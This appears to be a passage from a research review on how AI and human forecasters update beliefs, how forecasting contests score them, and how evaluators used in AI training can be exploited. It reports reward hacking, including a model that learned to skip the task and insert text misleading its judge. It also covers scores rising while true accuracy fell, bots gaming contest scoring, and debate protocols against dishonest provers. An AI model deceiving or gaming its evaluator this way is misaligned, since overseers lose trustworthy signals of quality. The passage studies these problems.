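Suppose a model has 60% confidence in half of a set of claims and 40% in the other half, and its confidence never changes. Each reading of that confidence is 10 points too high or too low, at random. A reading of 70% can only come from a belief of 60%, so later readings of the same claim will average 60%. A reading of 50% is equally likely to come from either belief.

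| Reading | Average next reading | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 40% | +10 points |

The slope is −0.5, although no belief has moved. The test for excess movement also gives a false positive. Two readings of the same belief differ by 20 points half the time, so the average squared change is 0.02 per step. The average uncertainty stays the same, so all of this apparent movement counts as excess.

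If the errors have variance σ² and the true beliefs have variance *V*, a rational forecaster's measured slope is −σ²/(*V* + σ²), and its measured movement is too high by 2σ² per step. Augenblick and Rabin had already worked out the effect on movement, but used it only to judge how large the errors would have to be. Akke and colleagues report that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 identified the bias in both measures during a search for bugs, but that its proposed correction was incomplete.

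To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier:

corrected score = cov(Δ*b*, earlier *b*) / cov(*b*, earlier *b*),

where cov is the covariance. The error in the earlier reading has no connection with the errors in the two later readings that make up the change. In the example, claims that read 70% at the earlier step average 60% at both later steps, so their average change is zero, as it should be.

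The correction for movement works because two consecutive changes share a reading. If that reading is 10 points too high, the change before it is 10 points too large and the change after it is 10 points too small. For a rational forecaster, the product of consecutive changes therefore averages −σ². Multiplying this average by −2 gives 2σ², the amount to subtract. In the example, this amount is 0.02, which is exactly the false excess.

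Akke and colleagues checked both corrections on a simulated agent that updated its beliefs perfectly but whose beliefs they read with noise.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The corrections assume that errors average zero and that the error at one step is unrelated to the error at the next. A judge that misreads a model in the same way each time would break these assumptions. The movement correction also treats every reversal as noise, so if a model overreacts and then backtracks, the correction removes some of the real overreaction.

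Independent errors lower the slope, so they cannot explain why He and colleagues found mostly positive scores. Such errors may have hidden some of the drift, and could account for the slightly negative scores in debates about forecasts. But the judge in that study gave its estimates for a whole chain of reasoning at once, so its errors at different steps may well have been related.

### Models that choose experiments

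Akke and colleagues applied the corrected measures to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find the best candidate in a large set, such as the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of candidates and received the results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, used the first model's reasoning to estimate the probability it assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. The analysis of beliefs covered six existing datasets from chemistry and biology.

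After correction, the models still overreacted to the results on all six. Their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and their Martingale Scores were negative. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ignored the reasoning and inferred beliefs from the candidates each model chose, so GPT-5-mini's misreading of the reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

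Prior knowledge made little difference to the overreaction. In one version, the researchers replaced the chemistry with meaningless categories, such as "birch" and "Lamborghini", and the model overreacted in much the same way.

These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose models received no new evidence while they reasoned. A model could stick too closely to its opinion while reasoning and still abandon it too readily when given new data. However, the two studies also used different models, tasks and judges, and neither varied only the presence of new data.

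The measures describe how beliefs change, not how good they are. Akke and colleagues note that an agent can have the martingale property and still search badly, or search well without it. Their models' beliefs were only modestly informative. The models gave a strong ingredient a higher probability than a weak one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also kept proposing candidates similar to those they had already tried, even though 92% of their reasoning mentioned exploration. When the researchers removed the list of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models chose candidates about which less was known.

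### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, use multiple-choice questions, so they can read a model's exact probability for each answer from its output and don't need a judge. They ask the model the same question many times in a row, showing it its earlier answers each time. The model learns nothing new about the question from its own answers, so its probabilities should not change on average.

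On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One is to start the list with a few "seed" answers that the model gave when asked the question separately. The other is to train the model so that its early probabilities match its later ones.

Less drift did not always mean better calibration. The table shows results on the common-sense test for the model without the extra training. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of right answers.

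| Seed answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.13 |
| One | 74% | 0.15 |
| Five | 78% | 0.20 |

More seeds reduced the drift and made the model more accurate, but also increased its calibration error. Asking the question once in the ordinary way also gave an accuracy of 78%, with a calibration error of 0.11. The model with both the extra training and five seeds had a lower calibration error, 0.07, and an accuracy of 77%. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift makes a model self-consistent but does not ensure good calibration. Their training method would stabilise a false belief as readily as a true one.

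### Reactions to news

Testing whether a model uses evidence well requires some standard for how much the evidence should change its forecast. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) use the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus as that standard. They paired questions with news headlines to create 1,613 cases, asked models for a forecast before and after showing them the news, and compared the change with the change in the crowd's forecast.

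The models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, changed their forecasts too little. They also often disagreed with the crowd about whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same. The best model matched the crowd's direction in only 35% of cases. When the researchers asked for the direction instead of two probabilities, the best result was 49%, so the models could judge what the news implied somewhat better than they could express it in numbers. The scale may be part of the problem, since the models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10 and could not report a change from 60% to 65%.

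When Yuan and colleagues gave the models every headline up to that date instead of only the latest, the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often. The crowd can be wrong, so the study measures agreement with informed people rather than with the best possible forecast.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how models change their beliefs with the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. All the models tested changed their beliefs too little, but larger models came closer to the theorem, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency with it and the logarithm of model size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' changes of belief fit Bayes' theorem less well as strategic games go on. Language models therefore do not always overreact to evidence. Whether they change their beliefs too much or too little seems to depend on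 the model, the kind of evidence and how much of it has accumulated.

### Confidence that grows during research

Forecasting agents search for their own evidence, so researchers can follow their beliefs through a whole investigation. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter agent, named PPO and GRPO after their training methods. From time to time, the agent condenses its findings into notes that include its current probability, then continues from the notes alone. Chai and colleagues compared the probabilities in the first and last notes on three sets of questions.

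| Agent | Questions | Brier score, first notes | Brier score, last notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO | FutureX | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| PPO | Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO | ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| GRPO | FutureX | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| GRPO | Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Both agents grew more confident on all three sets, where confidence is the probability given to the likelier side. A forecaster that learns something should usually become more confident, but its accuracy should improve too. On 229 ForecastBench questions, GRPO's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score got slightly worse, by a small enough amount that the change may be due to chance. If a calibrated forecaster's confidence rose by this much on every question, its score would be expected to improve by about 0.023.

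One example shows why a large change in a forecast can be hard to judge. GRPO first gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It then learned that a central character was half leprechaun, saw a high price on Polymarket and raised its forecast to 94%. A character did say it, so the revision was clearly an improvement and the mistake was in the first forecast. A forecaster with the martingale property that starts at 4% should reach 94% at most about one time in 23. One case doesn't establish a pattern, especially since Chai and colleagues picked it as an illustration, but an agent that often made such jumps would be overconfident in its first forecasts.

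### Passing the tests while ignoring evidence

A model can have a Martingale Score of zero and still violate the martingale property. If a model raised every probability by 10 points, the constant in the regression would absorb the change and the score would be zero, even though a trader could profit by buying before each revision and selling after it. A model that drifts on political questions and overreacts on scientific ones could also score zero if a researcher pools the two sets of questions. More detailed tests can catch some of these faults. For forecasts of a number, such as next year's inflation rate, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a test based on revisions to the whole probability distribution.

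A forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still give forecasts that are far from the best available. Suppose a company's products need a regulator's approval, and half of them get it. A forecaster reads only the company's press releases, which are slightly informative. It starts at 60% for half the products and 40% for the rest, and a later press release moves each forecast by 10 points, up as often as down.

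| First forecast | Second forecast | Products | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| 60% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 40% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 40% | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The average change is zero from either starting point, so the Martingale Score is zero. Every forecast moves by 10 points, so the average movement is 0.01, which equals the fall in average uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.23. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated at both stages, because each group's forecast equals its share of approvals, so adding the regulator's final decisions to the record would not reveal a fault either.

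Suppose a public inspection report predicts the decision correctly for 95% of the products in every row, but the forecaster never opens it. The forecaster's final Brier score is 0.23. Someone who read only the report and stated 95% or 5% accordingly would score 0.0475.

A trader that sees only the forecaster's probabilities cannot profit on average, whether it bets on the next revision or on the decision. A trader that also reads the inspection report can buy shares in the products the report favours and sell shares in the others, for an average profit of about 41 cents a share. The tests in this section mostly use the first kind of trader, because it needs no knowledge of the subject. To find out whether a forecaster has ignored the report, someone has to either read it or wait for the decisions and compare the forecaster's Brier score with that of a forecaster who read it.

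## Live forecasting records of AI systems

In a live contest, forecasters answer questions about future events, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Depending on the scoring method, a good result can mean that the other contestants could not beat a forecaster or that the forecaster's probabilities were right.

### Three scores and three verdicts

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests for people and for AI forecasting programs, or bots. It compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* defines for a claim that comes true as

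100 × ln(*a*/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave the claim. If the claim is false, the probabilities they gave to "no" take their place. A peer score compares a forecaster in the same way with everyone else who answered, so the peer scores on each question sum to zero.

The head-to-head score also measures the result of a bet. Suppose the second forecaster sells shares in "yes" and "no" at its own probabilities, and the first splits all its money between them in proportion to its own probabilities. When the question resolves, the first forecaster has *a*/*b* times the money it started with. A forecaster that keeps a positive average score against a rival could therefore exploit that rival.

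Which forecaster ranks first can depend on how they are scored. Suppose a market prices each of ten claims at 81 cents, and nine of them come true. Forecaster A gives each claim a 99% probability, while forecaster B copies the market price.

| Score | A (99%) | B (81%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0981 | 0.0981 | neither |
| Head-to-head score per claim | −11.4 | +11.4 | B |
| Profit from buying one share of each underpriced claim | 90 cents | 0 | A |

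The claims come true 90% of the time, and both forecasts are nine percentage points off, so their Brier scores are equal. A makes money because it bought claims that were priced too low. But A loses 294 points on the one claim that fails, more than it gains on the other nine combined. If A had staked all its money each time according to its own probabilities, it would have lost about two thirds of that money.

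### Professionals against bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, selected for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer. It also hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest and earlier results.

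| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | 1.25 |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 |

By betting at the bots' prices, the professionals could have increased their money by about 22% per question in spring 2025, but by only about 0.3% in summer 2026.

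The latest lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could be six points in either direction. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the result doesn't show that the two teams are equally good.

In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, a difference the average doesn't show. In the summer, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

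A bot can also gain points without forecasting better. Some questions have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Metaculus found that when such questions were set up for a continuous range, some bot makers raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People could not easily do the same because they have to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts these questions to a format that removes the advantage.

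*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of second place with 621. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

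Luck plays a large part in who comes first. Laertes was on the bot team in the spring, yet it did not make the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and professionals individually on the 99 shared questions. Its maker may have improved it since. That ranking also adds up points, so it rewards answering more questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average among the top 20 but came 15th because it answered only 71.

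### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are about data series, such as whether a stock will rise. It reports results on an index, which Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives as

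100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026) reports these standings in an October column, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

As Harford explains, a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that doesn't. The best forecasters are therefore still far from certain about most things.

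The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still ahead of the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. It quoted Nate Silver's prediction that AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen's that it would take one to two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

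However, the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how the adjustment can move a score. On the 57 market questions that have settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price, a lead of 0.017. To calculate their index, ForecastBench subtracts this lead from the market's average Brier score over all market questions. That average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 in four months as harder questions entered the pool, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Cassi's system now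 leads them with 76.6, a score that would have been well behind theirs in April.

### Forecasts borrowed from the market

Many ForecastBench entrants see a recent market price alongside each market question. Dominus calculates that submitting that price would earn an index of about 70.9 on these questions. Three quarters of leaderboard entries score no higher. Of the 527 forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

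ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. They score 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still less than they would score by copying the price exactly.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity because of the copying problem. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with market prices at 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters saw market prices too, though, and anyone who wants the best forecast should look at those prices. Copying makes the score hard to interpret, because a forecaster that copies a price gets credit for what the traders know and repeats their mistakes.

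A fair test is therefore whether an AI system adds any information beyond the market price. Murphy compared several agents with a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline's forecast is the market price where there is one and the past frequency elsewhere.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Data questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

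The agent's improvement on data questions is statistically significant, but its lead over the market price on 200 market questions could be due to chance. Similarly, Harford mentions that AI systems did no better or worse than the market at predicting interest rate decisions. So far, there is stronger evidence that AI systems can find patterns in data than that they know something traders don't.

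### Calibration beside accuracy

Chai and colleagues tested their agents and several leading models on 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026. The second column below shows how often each forecaster favoured the side that turned out right. The last column shows the Brier score it would have received if it had always stated that percentage as its confidence. For example, a forecaster that picks the right side 70% of the time and always says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

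| Forecaster | Right side favoured | Brier score | Score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 82% | 0.134 | 0.149 |
| PPO agent | 77% | 0.147 | 0.177 |
| Same agent before reinforcement learning | 78% | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 0.153 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73% | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 0.205 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3.6 | 70% | 0.221 | 0.211 |

The parts of the Brier score imply that a forecaster with calibrated confidence cannot score worse than the figure in the last column. Qwen3.6 does, so its confidence must have been miscalibrated on these questions. GPT-5.5 favoured the right side as often as Qwen3.6 but barely beat constant confidence, so its stated probabilities added little information beyond its choice of side. The PPO agent favoured the right side on one fewer question than its earlier version but has a clearly better Brier score, because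 it distributed its confidence better across the questions. All the models scored worse than the human benchmark.

One can also test calibration by trying to improve it. Murphy used past outcomes to correct the forecasts of an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro for general overconfidence or underconfidence, and found no clear gain. In preliminary tests with an older model, Kimi K2.5, the same correction raised the index by 0.7 points when the model was given the market price and by 1.5 points when it wasn't. The stronger model apparently had less of this error to correct.

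Overconfidence still seems to lose bots points in contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers. The feature that best distinguished the more successful winners from the others was a limit on how extreme a forecast could be (a correlation of 0.48). This makes sense under Metaculus's scoring, where one confident mistake can cancel many small gains, as happened to forecaster A.

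### Why profit and accuracy come apart

Profit from trading against real prices depends on whether a forecast is on the right side of the price, not on how close it is to the truth. Trading is therefore a limited test of accuracy, though it may seem the most demanding one because mistakes cost money.

Let *q* be the price of a claim, *f* the forecast and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose a trader buys *f* − *q* shares, so that it bets more the more it disagrees with the price. Its profit is (*f* − *q*)(*y* − *q*), and multiplying out gives

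2 × profit = [(*q* − *y*)² − (*f* − *y*)²] + (*f* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is how much lower the forecast's squared error is than the price's. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market always makes money with this rule, before fees. A forecaster with a worse Brier score also makes money if it disagrees with the price by enough.

For example, suppose a market prices many claims at 50 cents, 60% of them come true, and a forecaster gives each one an 80% chance. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.28, worse than the market's 0.25. Its forecasts are too high, but it is right that the claims are underpriced, so it makes money by buying 0.3 shares of each. It gains 10 cents a share on average, or 3 cents per claim.

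Conversely, a forecaster that copies a very accurate market price has an excellent Brier score but never trades. Even a forecaster that slightly improves on the price may earn nothing after fees, or may find too few shares on offer at that price to be worth trading. These problems also limit arbitrage in other markets.

Chai and colleagues report a measure called alpha for agents forecasting Polymarket questions. Investors usually use the word for a return above the market's, but here it equals, to within rounding, the human benchmark's Brier score minus the agent's. Every agent's alpha was negative, but this doesn't show that the agents would have lost money. If the PPO agent could have traded at the benchmark as a price, it would have made a profit with the rule above as long as its typical disagreement with that price was more than about 11 percentage points.

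The most striking trading results come from company founders. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes two whom Alexander met and believes. One said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. The other said they were beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

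Luck alone would rarely produce the first result. With fair bets, a trader's average wealth stays at $35, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. The result would be strong evidence of a real advantage if someone had picked this trader in advance. It is weaker evidence if the trader was noticed because of the profit, since thousands of others may have tried and failed. Even a real advantage does not have to come from better probabilities. A program can profit by reacting to news a few minutes before other traders, or by finding markets where most people bet for fun.

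### Leaked answers and linked questions

Live contests take months, so researchers often test models on past events instead, a method called backtesting. The model may have seen the outcome in its training data or find it while searching the web. Murphy chose questions from after the models' stated training cutoffs and added four safeguards. The search engine returned only older pages, a second model removed suspicious results, the data tools provided data only up to the forecast date, and the system blocked the pages that would settle each question. A later check still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

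Leaks appear in a small share of results but may affect a larger share of questions. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 20 results per question would encounter at least one leak on about a quarter of the questions, though not every leak reveals the answer. Contests that require forecasts before the event, such as those on Metaculus, avoid this problem.

Having few independent questions weakens both kinds of test. Murphy's 791 settled forecasts came from 355 distinct questions, because many of the forecasts concern the same series on several dates. One fall in the stock market could decide many of these forecasts at once, much as one digit of pi decides a cluster of claims in the example from logical induction. The superforecasters' record on ForecastBench comes from a single day's forecasts.

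Detecting small differences between forecasters takes far more data than most contests provide. If scores vary as much between questions as they did in Metaculus's spring tournament, a lead of 1.25 points would need about 800 independent questions to be statistically significant. Comparing forecasters on the same questions makes differences much easier to detect, since question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance, according to Murphy.

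A few outcomes reveal little about how a forecaster reasons. Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

### Questions that contests leave out

A forecasting contest needs questions that settle soon, and those in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament all settled between January and May. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions like these, but asks how far their success extends to other kinds of question.

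Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a policy would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody can observe both what happens with a policy and what happens without it, so a market cannot pay out on the comparison. The Institute is therefore trying *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

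Forecasts of AI progress show another weakness of contests. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous open Millennium Problems before the end of the year, and it did. Some experts doubt that this is a special failure. Errors in the same direction every year are harder to excuse than one such miss, because a good forecaster should sometimes see a 5% event happen.

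Scoring forecasters only against each other would not reveal such an error. If everyone gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, everyone gets a poor Brier score of 0.9025 but a peer score of zero. Forecasts of an event that may happen in 2060 won't have Brier scores for decades. Until then, one can only assume that skill at questions settled within months carries over to questions settled much later, though the results on conditional questions show that skill does not always carry over from one kind of question to another.

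## What each standard guarantees for judgments about safety

Forecasting contests leave out questions that settle late or never, as many questions about AI safety do. An evaluator may have to judge whether one answer is right, how often a system fails, or whether the system is safe to release. These judgments differ in who could bet against them and whether the bet would ever settle.

| Judgment | Who plays the trader | Does the bet settle? | If the evaluator is unexploitable | If the evaluator is correct |
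|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This answer is right" | The AI system that wrote the answer, or its opponent in a debate | Yes, if someone can check the answer | The system cannot keep gaining by misleading the evaluator | Right answers score high and wrong ones low, as far as the evidence allows |
| "This system fails in one case in 10,000" | Anyone who can pick out cases to bet on | One case at a time, over thousands of cases | In the long run, the stated rate fits the failures in the settled cases | The stated rate is the true one for the stated conditions |
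| "Releasing this system is safe" | Almost nobody | Once at most, and only after a release | Almost nothing follows for this release | The developer has the right probability to base the decision on |

### Evaluators that face an opponent

Training a language model on an evaluator's scores makes high-scoring answers more common, which puts the model in the trader's position. If the score is the evaluator's probability that an answer is right, a wrong answer with a score of 90% is like a worthless share that the model has sold to the evaluator for 90 cents. Training leads the model to produce more of these answers.

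*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a small example in which a model can give three answers to a question and the evaluator's score is 60% true quality and 40% irrelevant appeal.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

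Before training, the evaluator's scores correlate strongly with true quality (0.88) because C is so rare. But C has the highest score, so a model trained hard enough on these scores will always give C, and average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.4. An evaluator can be accurate on the answers a model usually gives and still be exploitable by the model it helps to train.

Some exploitable errors do no harm in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the evaluator still ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. A trader could profit from the inflated scores, but the model would learn nothing bad from them. Errors do harm when they make some bad answers score higher than good ones.

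### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect by using one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimized model and the original, and then declined.

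Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with newer models. Their gold judge was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three language models. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually got the top score from them, but the gold judge's scores for these models rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Yet on a fixed set of ordinary answers, the largest of these judges agreed closely with the gold judge (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

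The gold judge was also exploitable, so a rising gold score did not show that a model's answers were good. Gold scores kept rising for models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these models had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge into approving. The same model won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, where the judge was a different model, GPT-4.1.

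The loss is easier to measure when the right answer is known. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning, with accuracy measured on 84 separate test questions early in training.

| Training step | Score used in training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and the reverse happened on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

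### Prover-estimator debate

One proposed defence is debate, in which a second AI system helps the evaluator and is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. In the original form of debate, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until a person can check the claim that remains. A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it.

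The standard example is a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but has only a one in ten chance of picking it. After five such rounds, the chance of having picked the false claim every time is 1 in 100,000.

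Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. The prover still breaks up the argument, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to state probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover then picks the claim to examine next and bets that the estimator's probability is too low or too high, or doesn't bet. If *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim, the prover receives

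stake × (outcome − *p*)

if it bets that *p* is too low, and the negative of this if it bets that *p* is too high. This is the profit from buying or selling shares at the estimator's price. In the last round, human judgment decides the outcome. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws random truth values for the smaller claims from the estimator's own probabilities, then works out whether the current claim would be true. These earlier bets therefore test whether the estimator's probabilities fit together from one round to the next.

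In the example, the estimator can give 0% to "the number is prime" and say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with equal chances for each, so it gives 90% to each claim that a range has no factor. A prover that buys any of these claims at 90 cents is right nine times in ten and breaks even. To profit, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor, so the estimator defeats the dishonest argument without finding the flaw.

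The estimator's probabilities must pass every test that a prover with a stated amount of computing power can run. This is a version of outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues proposed for predictions about patients. The proof uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever a prover can tell the true answers from answers drawn with these probabilities, the procedure shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference. It stops when no prover can tell them apart. The number of shifts has a fixed limit, so the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each claim splits into only a few smaller ones.

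Nobody can run this procedure, because every step uses the true answers. It proves that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

### From a good price to a correct verdict

Withstanding the prover's bets is not enough to make the final verdict correct, because an honest prover must also be able to win. This requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

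Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. That conclusion is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore mean a 100% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ is 4. A 100-step proof is much more fragile. Each step could have only a 1% chance of error and the proof could still be certain to contain one, so ρ is 100. An estimator could then reject a valid proof while giving each step a 99% chance of being correct, and an honest prover could win only a cent on any step it challenged.

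For stable arguments, an honest prover eventually profits from a dishonest estimator. If the estimator's first probability is wrong, either the error continues until a person checks the last claim, or the estimator switches to correct probabilities that are inconsistent with its earlier ones. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

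The main theorem compares the payoffs. Let *d* be the number of times the argument is broken up. On nearly all questions, an honest prover can expect at least

1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers a share *s* of questions correctly can expect on average at most

*s*/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator has enough computing power. When η is small enough, a prover that is often wrong earns less than an honest one. A developer can therefore judge whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, without knowing the right answers.

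Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from this that the prover will answer more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for any chosen ε, under four assumptions:

- The people who check the final claims are right.
- The prover can find a stable argument on nearly every question.
- It can correctly answer every smaller claim in that argument.
- Training brings the prover to its best strategy against an estimator that responds as well as it can.

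The second and third assumptions are demanding. If ρ is 4 and the argument is broken up three times, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256. To guarantee that it answers more than 95% of questions correctly, each of these two assumptions may fail on at most one question in 25,600. (The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026 and corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.)

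If an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol errs towards rejection. An estimator can still withstand false arguments, but it may also reject true ones that it cannot tell apart from them. Any evaluator with an opponent faces this trade-off. Suppose a model can write wrong answers that look exactly like right ones. To avoid exploitation, the evaluator must lower the probability it gives all such answers to the share that are right. If the model writes mostly wrong answers, the few right ones will also get a low probability.

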